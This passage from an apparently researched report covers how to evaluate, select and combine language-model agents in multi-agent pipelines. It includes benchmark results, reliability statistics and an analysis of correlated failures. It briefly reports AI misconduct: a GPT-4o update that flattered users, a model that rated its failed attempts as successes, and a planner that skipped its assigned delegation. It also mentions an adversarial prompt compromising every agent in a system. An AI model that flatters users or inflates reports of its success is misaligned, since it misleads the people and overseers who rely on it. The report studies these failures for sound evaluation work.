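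In this kind of test, as in the revising test in X-MAS-Bench, a reviewer that is given the problem can ignore the draft and solve the problem again. A model that answers well will then look good at revising, whether or not it can find the flaw in someone else's work.

Picking the best of several finished attempts avoids that problem, because the model can't substitute an attempt of its own. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, a leading model with downloadable weights, with two models small enough to run on a laptop. The tasks, such as repairing software or setting up a service, were done by typing commands.

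On one set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.2 succeeded on 72.8% of single tries, and Tmax-9B, the better small model, succeeded on 55.1%. With 32 tries per task, GLM-5.2 solved 92.0% of the tasks at least once and Tmax-9B solved 84.0%, so the extra tries closed more than half of the gap. But a pipeline benefits from extra tries only if its selector, the component that picks one output from several, can identify a successful one.

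To test this, the researchers gave each model the same 32 attempts at every task. Choosing at random would have picked a successful attempt 42.0% of the time, and choosing perfectly would have done so 85.0% of the time. GLM-5.2 picked a successful attempt 64.6% of the time, and Tmax-9B did so 55.4% of the time. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B, the other small model, succeeded in only one of its 32 attempts but rated 31 of them as successes.

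GLM-5.2 had produced all the attempts in this pool, and judges may favour work that resembles their own, but it kept its lead when the attempts came from the other models. The models thus ranked in the same order for solving and judging. A developer could make up for a small model's weakness at solving by running it many times, but would still need a better model to choose among the results.

How much a critic's quality matters depends on the model it reviews. In *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report*, Hua, Karne and colleagues (2026) paired nine models as answerers with the same nine as critics on 200 mathematics questions, allowing up to three retries. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered, accuracy varied by only 2.9 points across critics, since there were few errors to catch. When Claude 3 Haiku, a much older and weaker model, answered, accuracy was 90% with Opus as the critic and 59% with Qwen3 32B.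 Yet Ministral 3 8B, a small model that got about 87% right, did almost equally well with every critic, perhaps because it couldn't make use of better criticism.

Tool use fits the pattern less well. Hua and colleagues found that Opus, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3 Next 80B tied at 70% on 200 tasks that required calling software functions over several turns. On graduate-level science questions, they scored 75%, 73% and 51%. A developer who chose an agent by its science score would have rejected Qwen3 Next, even though it matched Opus at tool use for about a thirtieth of the cost.

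### Planning and directing other agents

The largest reversal in the 2026 studies was in planning. Hua and colleagues also tested all 81 pairings of nine planners and nine solvers on 199 questions that require facts from several articles. The planner was supposed to pass work to the solver, which had search tools. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best solver for most planners. The top pair, with Ministral 3 8B as planner and Opus as solver, answered 74.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 31.7% when Opus did both jobs.

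Every pairing with Opus as the planner scored near 32%, whichever model was the solver, because Opus tended to answer from memory instead of delegating. In seven of those nine pairings, the solver never ran. This shows that Opus didn't do its assigned job in this set-up, not that it is bad at breaking a question into parts. A firmer instruction, or software that rejects answers from the planner, might make it delegate.

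It also does not show that Ministral is an exceptional planner. The four best planners for Opus were within 2.2 points of one another, and the standard error of each score is about 3 points. A planner's results also depended on the model it planned for. Qwen3 32B was one of those four, but when it planned for Claude Haiku 4.5, accuracy fell to 26.6%. Haiku got 64.1% with gpt-oss-120b as its planner.

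An orchestrator has a harder job than a planner because it decides after every step which agent should act next. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept a team of seven agents on older GPT-4 models and changed only the orchestrator. The team completed 44.1% of 679 tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro as orchestrator, 29.6% with GPT-4.1 and 11.7% with GPT-4.1's successor, GPT-5. The standard errors are 2 percentage points or less, so sampling luck can't account for the gaps.

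Zhu and colleagues attribute such failures to a "Reasoning Trap", in which a model's own long reasoning crowds out its instructions and its team's reports. They found some support for this: turning down GPT-5's reasoning raised the share of steps it got right from 25.1% to 30.2%. But Gemini got 53.3% right, so most of the gap between the two models must come from something else.

Part of this result may come from how the test was built. The researchers worked backwards from a known solution to create each task and simulated tool results along that route, so an orchestrator that took another sensible route might have found nothing useful. GPT-5's choice of agents resembled the reference solution far less than Claude Sonnet 4.5's did. But following the expected route didn't guarantee success. Claude got the highest share of steps right, 60.8%, and completed only 29.3% of the tasks.

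*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) scores the plans themselves, and GPT-5 looks much better there. When models had to plan a whole task in advance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 79%, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 77%. When the researchers added tools that the task didn't require, Gemini fell to 70%, Claude to 67% and GPT-5 to 55%. The extra tools lowered GPT-5's score by only 7 points when it could plan one step at a time.

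GPT-5 can evidently plan well when it has only the tools it needs, and its trouble seems to come from having to ignore tools it doesn't need. An orchestrator that chooses among seven agents and reads a growing number of their reports also has to ignore a lot of irrelevant information. The planner in the financial pipeline might likewise do well with access to the company's filings and a calculator, but much worse with access to every database the firm owns.

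## How should a model's unevenness be measured?

Raw scores from different tests can't be compared directly, as the coding results in X-MAS-Bench showed. To measure unevenness, a researcher has to put the scores on a common scale and then separate real differences between tasks from those due to chance.

### An index built on human scores

Morris and colleagues use human performance as the common scale. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide the result by the standard deviation of the human scores, which is roughly how far a typical person's score is from the average. This gives a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the model scores above or below the average person.

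At some tasks, such as multiplying long numbers, a computer outdoes people by so much that one z-score would swamp all the others. The researchers therefore clip the z-scores at a limit *C*. If *C* is 3, anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores across the *N* tasks:

*J* = √( (1/*N*) Σ (*zᵢ* − *z̄*)² )

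Here *zᵢ* is the clipped z-score on task *i*, and *z̄* is the average across tasks. The index is 0 if the model is equally far above or below people at every task, and it can't exceed *C*.

For example, Morris and colleagues compared two Google models on two tests. AIME 2025 is an American school mathematics contest with 15 problems, on which people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of abstract visual puzzles, on which people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points.

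| Model | AIME score | z-score | ARC-AGI-1 score | z-score | Average z-score | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the mathematics z-score is (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99 and the visual z-score is (41 − 64.2)/22.8 = −1.02. Each is about 1.50 from their average, so the index is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on both tests but improved much more on the visual puzzles. Its index is 0.91, so its performance is more even by this measure.

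With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the z-scores, and it doesn't measure performance in coding, medicine or any other area. The tests also have ceilings. Gemini 2.5 Pro already had 88% of the available marks in mathematics, which left its successor little room to improve there. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57 and an index of 0.47. Any model that approaches full marks will therefore look smooth, even if harder tests would reveal a large gap.

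### Which people, and which tasks?

The index also depends on which people the model is compared with. The mathematics baseline in the example comes from people good enough to enter a selective contest, while the puzzle baseline comes from the general public. Suppose ordinary adults would solve one AIME problem on average, with a standard deviation of two. Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics z-score would then be 6.1, which clipping reduces to 3, and its index would rise from 1.50 to 2.01. Gemini 3 Pro would also get a 3 in mathematics, so the index would no longer reflect its improvement there.

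Analysts are the natural baseline for a firm that wants a model to do an analyst's work. Morris and colleagues likewise consider experts a particularly useful comparison for practical skills with economic consequences.

The tasks for measuring a model's unevenness could be chosen in three ways. A list of cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, needs only ten or twenty entries, but it may not predict how well a model does real work. Practical skills are easier to relate to a job, though one European catalogue of them has about 14,000 entries. The list could also be based on what people use models for, but those uses change as the economy does.

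The choice of tasks matters because the index counts every task equally. If we added three more mathematics contests to the two tests above, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a z-score of 1.99 on each, its index would fall from 1.50 to 1.20 without any change in the model. A researcher could easily add such overlapping tests by accident, since tests in the same category tend to rank models similarly, as Epoch AI's correlations show.

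A test may also fail to measure the ability it is named after. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that a model may have seen a benchmark's questions during training, that answer keys contain errors, and that changing only the names in arithmetic problems can shift a score substantially. An unusually high score in a model's profile may therefore reflect memorised answers, and an unusually low one may reflect a faulty test.

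Even with a good list, a developer can't tell from one number which jobs to avoid giving a model. A model that was strong at puzzles and weak at mathematics could have the same index as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a model that was equally bad at everything would have an index of 0. The index also reflects luck. A single AIME problem is worth 0.29 standard deviations, so a model with no real peaks or dips would still appear somewhat uneven.

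### Splitting scores into their sources

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, can separate luck from unevenness. A pupil's essay mark depends on the pupil, the question, the marker and the day. Classical test theory puts everything except the pupil into a single error term. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains that generalizability theory splits this error into parts, so an examiner can see whether to add questions or markers.

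For language models, the parts include the model, the task, the combination of the two, and the run. In this invented example, two models take three tests twice each:

| | Tax | Law | Charts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 83, 79 | 63, 67 | 50, 48 | 65 |
| Model B | 58, 60 | 57, 53 | 49, 53 | 55 |
| Average | 70 | 60 | 50 | 60 |

Model A scores 5 points above the overall average of 60, and the tax test is 10 points easier than average. If nothing else mattered, A would score 60 + 5 + 10 = 75 on tax. It averages 81, 6 points more. The chart test is 10 points harder than average, so A would be expected to score 60 + 5 - 10 = 55, but it averages 49, 6 points less. These differences are the model-by-task interaction. They show that A is unusually good at tax and unusually bad at charts, given its overall strength and each test's difficulty.

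Squaring each kind of deviation and averaging over all 12 scores shows how much of the variation comes from each source:

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Model: A is better than B overall | 25.0 | 21% |
| Task: tax is easier than charts | 66.7 | 56% |
| Model by task: A is better at tax than its average suggests | 24.0 | 20% |
| Run: the same model gets different scores on the same test | 3.0 | 3% |

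The interaction is the part of the unevenness that a developer can reduce by choosing a different model. Model A scores 32 points lower on charts than on tax. Of those, 20 points reflect how much harder the charts test is for the two models on average, and the other 12 are specific to A. Model B does about as well as A on charts despite being 10 points worse overall, so a firm that mostly reads charts gains nothing from A's higher average.

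The size of the interaction describes this pair of models, not A alone, and adding a third model would change it. It also includes some run-to-run noise, which accounts for about 1 of the 24 in this example. A full analysis subtracts that noise, but this requires more than one run per test, because a single-run design "cannot compute its own noise floor" (Anand, 2026, *Ask Which, Not How Good*).

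Real interactions can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, directly and through three kinds of scaffold. A scaffold is the software that feeds a model its inputs and turns its outputs into actions. One scaffold split each question among several model calls and merged their answers. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, this scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, and an average over models would have hidden both changes.

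In the same study, Gringras estimated the reliability of a combined safety score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. Six models and four benchmarks are probably too few to determine whether such a score is useless or quite reliable.

### Why more tasks may not fix a ranking

A common response to a noisy benchmark is to add more tasks. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) used generalizability theory to work out when this helps. Their main results cover nine benchmarks of agents, on which 54 models ran through 13 scaffolds. They define the reliability of a ranking of models as

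*M* / ( *M* + *MT*/*t* + *MS*/*s* + *E*/(*t* × *s*) )

*M* is the variance due to lasting differences between models, *MT* the variance due to the interaction between model and task, *MS* the variance due to the interaction between model and scaffold, and *E* the remaining variance. The test uses *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds. A reliability of 1 means the ranking would stay the same with new tasks and scaffolds, and a reliability near 0 means the ranking mostly reflects the tasks and scaffolds the testers happened to choose.

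Adding tasks shrinks only the terms that contain *t*. Suppose *M* = 1, *MT* = 2, *MS* = 1 and *E* = 3. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability is 0.64. An unlimited number of tasks would raise it only to 0.67, because some models would still suit those two scaffolds better than others. Using four scaffolds with the original 50 tasks would raise it to 0.77.

Hardy and colleagues found this pattern in real leaderboards. The reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 across the nine benchmarks, and adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised it by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, which tests the use of websites, reliability would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153.

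When the researchers ranked combinations of model and scaffold instead of models alone, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99. So a leaderboard can reliably identify the best complete system without showing which model would do best in a different scaffold. This matters for pipelines because a pipeline is itself a scaffold, and usually one the leaderboard doesn't include.

Six of the nine benchmarks used only two scaffolds, so the estimates of scaffold effects are rough. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between rankings from different scaffolds was 0.15, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.58. The finding that extra tasks can't remove a scaffold's influence follows from the formula, so it doesn't depend on these estimates.

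Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. The full set of tests cost more than $47,000, but Hardy and colleagues project that running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144.

This is good advice for choosing the best model overall, but following it averages out each model's particular strengths. A developer assigning models to jobs wants to know those strengths, which appear in the interaction between model and task that an overall ranking treats as error.

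Using a model to score answers creates a similar limit. A judge biased toward one model's style stays biased however many answers it scores. Anand analysed 350,000 scores from such judges and found that on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, a single judge could never exceed a reliability of 0.80, even if it came from a panel of current models. Adding a second judge helps. Asking which of two answers is better, instead of asking for a mark out of five, also helps and raised the limit to 0.99. But in these comparisons judges favoured the answer they saw first by 8.6 percentage points, so each judge has to see each pair in both orders.

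### Measuring consistency separately

Run-to-run consistency needs a measure of its own, since an uneven model can be steady and an even one erratic. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, proposed twelve metrics of how dependably an agent behaves, in four groups:

- consistency, which includes whether repeated runs succeed equally often, take similar steps and cost similar amounts;
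- robustness to faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions;
- predictability, meaning whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results;
- safety, meaning how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does.

The most useful metric for separating consistency from unevenness is outcome consistency. The researchers run each of *T* tasks several times and record *pₜ*, the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at task *t*. The metric is the average of (2*pₜ* − 1)² over all the tasks:

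*C* = (1/*T*) Σ (2*pₜ* − 1)²

A task on which the agent succeeds half the time contributes 0, the lowest possible value. At a success rate of 0.9, 2*p* − 1 is 0.8, so the task contributes 0.8², or 0.64. A task on which the agent always succeeds contributes 1.

A task on which the model always fails also has a consistency of 1, so the metric has to be read alongside accuracy. The two models in the earlier accounting example both score 60%, but the one that gets the same questions right every time has a consistency of 1, while the other has a consistency of 0.04.

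Using few runs per task makes an agent look steadier than it is. Rabanser and colleagues used five, which can't split evenly between success and failure. An agent with exactly a 50% chance of success on every task would score 0.2 on average instead of 0. This matters little when every model gets the same number of runs, but a score from five runs isn't comparable with one from fifty.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest.

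Outcome consistency was low for every model, and agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Over the two years, overall reliability (an average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores) improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, although accuracy rose a great deal. Most models coped well with faulty tools, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. Newer models stated more realistic confidence overall, but on GAIA they were no better than older models at giving higher confidence to their successful attempts than to their failed ones, so a pipeline's designer couldn't rely on stated confidence to decide which answers to check.

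Neither a model's size nor its average score is a safe guide to its consistency. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. Smaller models may also score well on outcome consistency because they fail hard tasks every time. By contrast, *AutoLab* (2026), a benchmark of long research and engineering tasks, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was both the best and the steadiest of 11 models, while three of the four weakest varied a lot between attempts. Kimi K2.6 scored in the middle but was among the most erratic.

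The two studies also had limits of their own. *AutoLab* ran each task only three times, and Rabanser's team used one scaffold per benchmark.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, used another measure of consistency, the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from some tasks being harder than others. The rest comes from differences between runs of the same task. On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-4o with web search got 6.6% of the answers right over 64 runs per question. Its intraclass correlation was 0.30, so about 70% of the variation was between runs. GPT-5 got 44.2% right with a correlation of 0.63, so it was both more accurate and more consistent.

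The intraclass correlation depends on the tasks as well as the model. An agent with a 90% chance of success at every task would have a correlation of 0, because no task is harder for it than any other. Its outcome consistency would be 0.64, which describes its behavior more fairly. Outcome consistency is also easier to interpret when comparing models that might be used in a pipeline.

### The same model in two workloads

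A benchmark can be accurate and still mislead a particular user. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), an economics paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, presents a model of this problem. In the model, a system does worse for a user than on the benchmark exactly when the tasks the user needs most are the ones the system handles worst.

The reason is simple arithmetic. If *w* is a category's share of the user's work, *b* its share of the benchmark and *L* the model's loss in that category, then

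user's loss − benchmark loss = Σ (*w* − *b*) × *L*

The difference is positive when high-loss tasks make up a larger share of the user's work than of the benchmark. Suppose an investment firm is choosing between two models for its credit desk, which mostly reads company filings, and its equity desk, which mostly reads charts. The benchmark has equal numbers of four kinds of task.

| Kind of task | Model A's errors | Model B's errors | Share of credit desk's work | Share of equity desk's work |
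|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filings | 5% | 12% | 60% | 10% |
| Contracts | 10% | 14% | 20% | 10% |
| Forecasts | 15% | 18% | 10% | 20% |
| Charts | 30% | 20% | 10% | 60% |

A has an error rate of 15% on the benchmark and B has 16%, which makes A look slightly better for both desks. A is much better on the credit desk, where its error rate is 9.5% against B's 13.8%, but worse on the equity desk, where its error rate is 22.5% against B's 18.2%.

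The same numbers can be used to work out which improvements are worthwhile. Halving A's errors on charts would cut its benchmark error rate by less than 4 points, to 11.25%. It would cut the error rate for the equity desk by 9 points and for the credit desk by 1.5. Gans therefore wants providers to publish results by category, so that each organisation can apply its own weights.

Gans (2026) was more pessimistic in an earlier version of his theory, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. He imagines a bridge with equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans, where the longer spans are more dangerous. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres, but a person crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long ones, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. The spans represent gaps in what a model knows, and users meet the large gaps more often because they cover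 more ground.

That holds if a user's tasks are spread evenly across everything a model might face and the benchmark gives each gap the same weight. Real workloads are more concentrated. Most of the credit desk's tasks are ones A does well, so the desk gets better results than the benchmark suggests. The condition in the later paper covers both cases, but a firm must know its own mix of tasks to apply it.

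Usage logs may not show that mix. Gans points out that people who have learned which tasks a model fails at stop giving it those tasks, and may then not notice when a new version can do them. If analysts have stopped asking the model for charts, the log will contain few charts even if they spend half their day on them. Records of the work analysts need to do are a better source.

### A protocol for choosing models

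A developer can combine these methods to test candidate models before building a pipeline. Suppose the firm has three candidates and its work covers filings, contracts and charts.

1. Set up a grid of agent functions by task domains. Five functions and three domains give 15 cells for each model. Within a cell, everything except the model should stay fixed, as in X-MAS-Bench. In the evaluating cells, the firm should record the share of errors caught separately from the share of correct answers approved. Tasks from its own files are best, because the models are less likely to have seen them in training.

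2. Run every task several times. If the aim is only to estimate an average score, extra tasks are worth more than extra runs. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, 100 tasks with four runs each gave a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. Measuring consistency does require repeats, and five per task is a reasonable start. The firm should check that the repeats are real. In Anand's study, the software that passed requests to the models initially returned a stored copy of an earlier answer in 99.8% of the repeated cases, which would have made every judge look perfectly consistent.

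3. Vary the wording of the prompts. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), averaging over several wordings reduces the error from any one of them. More runs don't remove the effect of a fixed choice such as the scoring method, so the firm should try more than one method and report how the results change.

4. Compare models on the same tasks. Suppose A gets 80 of 100 tasks right and B gets 70. Treated as separate samples, the 10-point gap has a standard error of 6.1 points and could easily be luck. Now suppose that 14 tasks were right only for A and four only for B. The standard error of the paired comparison is only 4.1 points. McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend, gives (|14 − 4| − 1)²/(14 + 4) = 4.5. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about one time in twenty.

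5. Give an interval for every score and every gap. Five runs of 100 tasks are not 500 separate tasks, so the firm should first average the runs of each task. It can then draw new samples of tasks from its list at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate the gap a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. If two models differ on a fifth of the tasks, 100 tasks per cell will measure the gap to within about 9 points either way. That is enough to find a serious weakness but not to rank close rivals. *CogArena* (2026), which tested agents on interactive psychology experiments, had at most ten sessions per cell. The intervals for different models overlapped on most tasks, so it compared models only on totals.

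6. Report the worst cell as well as the mean. The lowest of 15 scores is partly bad luck: a model with a true score of 80% everywhere would typically have a worst cell of about 73% with 100 tasks in each. Before rejecting a model for a weak cell, the firm should test that cell again with new tasks.

7. Weight the domains by the firm's own workload, and by what an error costs. A misread guarantee may do more damage than a dozen misread charts. Weighting makes much less sense across functions, because good answering can't make up for a bad plan. The firm should look at each function separately and choose a model that is good enough at the job.

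8. Keep the result of every task, not just the averages. The firm will need them to find out whether two models make the same mistakes.

With 100 tasks per cell and five runs per task, the full grid for three models takes 22,500 runs. A firm that can't afford this could begin by running 30 tasks per cell once each, enough to reveal gaps of about 20 points. It could then spend the rest of its budget on new tasks in the cells where the models seem to differ and where mistakes are expensive.

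## Why do agents built on one model fail together?

Agents on one model fail together because they share things that can go wrong. Engineers use the term "common cause" for a single fault or event that makes several components fail at once. A single-model pipeline has three main ones:

- The agents share a model, so they have the same gaps in knowledge and tend to misread the same things.
- They often work from the same input, such as a filing or a set of instructions, and a flaw in it can mislead all of them.
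- They depend on the same service, which can fail or change for all of them at once.

These causes need different remedies. A reviewer on another company's model may have learned a rule that the answerers haven't, and it keeps running if the answerers' provider goes down. But it can't correct a wrong number in a filing.

### The same weights

Every copy of a model uses the same weights, the numbers the model learned in training. An instruction to act as a sceptical auditor may make a copy check more carefully, but it can't supply an accounting rule the model never learned.

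*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) calls this kind of shared failure "monoculture collapse". It gives the hypothetical example of a fraud-detection system with five agents, each a copy of the same model fine-tuned (trained further) for a particular job. Fraudsters discover a wording pattern that the original model misclassifies. All five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Further training could remove such a blind spot, but only if someone knew about it.

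The idea predates these systems. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising "algorithmic monoculture" in 2021. Their work concerned separate decision-makers, such as employers screening applicants. Each employer may do best by adopting the same accurate scoring rule, but an applicant whom that rule wrongly rejects is then rejected by all of them. Together, the employers can do worse than if they had used less accurate rules that made different mistakes.

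A developer who chooses each agent's model separately can have the same problem as the employers, but can avoid it more easily because the developer makes all the choices and bears the consequences of bad ones.

Cohen and colleagues also distinguish shared errors that retraining on the same data can fix from those it can't. Suppose that, on average, one loan in a thousand goes to an unusual kind of sound business, and several lenders each train a simple model on the same 1,000 past loans. There is a 37% chance that those loans include no such business. In that case, all the models may reject these businesses, and retraining won't help because nothing in the data sets them apart. Cutting that chance to 1% would take about 4,600 loans. Other errors come from random choices made during training, and a second run on the same data can avoid them.

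Their theorems are about training classifiers, not calling a trained language model, but a similar limit applies to repeated calls to the same model. A second call may correct an arithmetic slip, but probably not a misunderstanding that the model learned in training.

### The same input

A flawed document can mislead agents whether or not they share a model. If the manufacturer's filing lists the company's debts in thousands of dollars but labels them as millions, both answerers may report a figure a thousand times too large, and the reviewer will find that it matches the filing.

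Out-of-date documents cause similar trouble. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an old version of a procedure. The language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Each component, examined alone, seems to have worked. Checking the procedure's date would help, but having more agents read it wouldn't.

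In a pipeline, agents also write one another's inputs, so a false statement in the planner's brief can mislead every later agent.

Shared weights and shared input often cause failures together. In the earlier factory sale example, the filing was accurate, but the agents' shared model misread it. People can also exploit such weaknesses. Reid and colleagues warn that a single adversarial prompt (text written to make a model misbehave) could affect every agent in a system.

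One way to find the source of a shared error is to give the same page to a competent person. If the person reads it correctly, the problem is probably in the model. If the person makes the same mistake, a second source, such as the lender's records, is likely to help more than a second model.

### The same service

Developers usually reach a commercial model through its provider's servers, which can fail for every customer at once. On 29 September 2026, errors affected Anthropic's chat service, its coding and office agents, and some requests to its API, which other companies' software uses to call its models. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026), the errors began at 14:00 UTC, and most services had recovered by 14:59. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude hit by widespread service outage (updated)* (2026) describes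 an outage on 2 March in which most users who reported problems couldn't log in, but some API functions also failed.

Using several models from one provider gives limited protection against agents failing together. NoCrash's *Is Claude / Anthropic down?*, a page that tracks Anthropic's status reports, lists an incident on 24 August 2026 that affected four Claude models at once.

A provider can also withdraw a model. On 12 June 2026, the White House ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not apply the order to only some users, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order*. Fable 5 had been public for three days, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models*. Bloomberg Government's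 *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries. Anthropic's older models stayed available, so in this case a second Claude model would have kept a pipeline running. Both withdrawn models were back in service by late August.

When a model gets worse but keeps answering, the problem is harder to notice than an outage or a withdrawal, because the pipeline still produces reports and the reviewer may get worse along with the agents it reviews.

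This happened to Claude in August and early September 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes three separate bugs in Anthropic's systems. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic admitted that it took too long to notice the problems. The bugs affected more than one model, including the old Opus 3, according to Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025).

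In the worst hour, the bugs affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). If a report took five calls to the model and the bugs struck calls at random, about 58% of the reports written in that hour would have included at least one affected call, but only about one in 10,000 would have had all five affected. A fault like this raises every agent's error rate for a time but rarely makes them all fail on the same report.

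In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o for everyone who used it in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began to withdraw the update on 28 April. This account concerns ChatGPT, not developers' pipelines, but a pipeline that received such an update in every role would have had a more agreeable reviewer and combiner within days.

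In spring 2026, the problem lay in the software around the model. Three changes worsened Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and two related products, as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster. It reversed this on 7 April after users complained.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that repeatedly discarded the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The agent became forgetful and repeated itself until a fix on 10 April.
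- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the agent worse at coding. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

Each change affected at least two Claude models, so a team that mixed those models would still have been affected. The affected products included the Agent SDK, which developers use to build their own agents. Developers who called the models directly through the API were not affected.

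The companies' own tests missed these problems at first. The instruction to be brief passed several weeks of internal testing before a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop. Human reviewers, automated reviewers and several kinds of software test all missed the bug. OpenAI's standard tests and a small user trial showed good results. Some expert testers felt the new GPT-4o was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy.

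A developer can look for a sudden drop in performance by rerunning a fixed set of tasks with known answers every day. These tests can still miss a fault that occurs only under certain conditions, such as in sessions left idle for an hour.

### How shared failures weaken a vote

Suppose three agents answer the same yes-or-no question, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the pipeline takes the majority answer. The vote fails when at least two agents are wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability is

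3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

The first term covers the three ways exactly two agents can be wrong, and the second covers the case where all three are wrong. The vote cuts the error rate from 10% to less than a third of that.

Now suppose that half of each agent's failures come from a common cause. On 5% of questions, the common cause makes all three agents wrong. On the other 95%, each agent fails separately with a probability of 5.26%, which keeps its overall error rate at 10%. At least two agents then fail on 0.80% of those questions, so the vote fails with probability

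0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0080 = 0.058, or 5.8%.

If all the failures are shared, the vote fails 10% of the time and the two extra agents are useless.

Adding more agents can't fix this. With eleven independent agents, the vote would fail about 0.03% of the time, but with half of the failures shared, it would fail 5.0% of the time. A common cause makes all the agents subject to it fail together, however many there are.

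When an answer is a number instead of yes or no, agents can be wrong in different ways. If three agents report three different debt figures, none has a majority, and the disagreement shows that something needs checking. A shared cause of error is more dangerous because it can lead the agents to the same wrong figure.

### The effective number of agents

The correlation between two agents' errors describes how far their failures overlap. If each agent is wrong with probability *p*, the correlation is

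*r* = ( P(both wrong) − *p*² ) / ( *p*(1 − *p*) )

The correlation between two agents' failures, *r*, is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. A developer who has kept the result of every task can calculate it. Suppose two agents check the same 100 figures and each gets 10 wrong, including six that both get wrong. Then *r* is (0.06 − 0.01)/0.09, or about 0.56. Independent agents would typically have shared only one wrong figure.

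The effective number of agents converts this correlation into a team size. Statisticians use the same correction for surveys, where ten people from one household tell a pollster less than ten strangers would. Consider the share of *n* agents that answer correctly. If the agents are independent, its variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. If each pair has correlation *r*, the variance is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times as large, because every agent's result now partly repeats the others'. The number of independent agents that would give the same variance is

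effective number = *n* / ( 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* )

As *n* grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/*r*.

| Correlation | 3 agents | 10 agents | 30 agents | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

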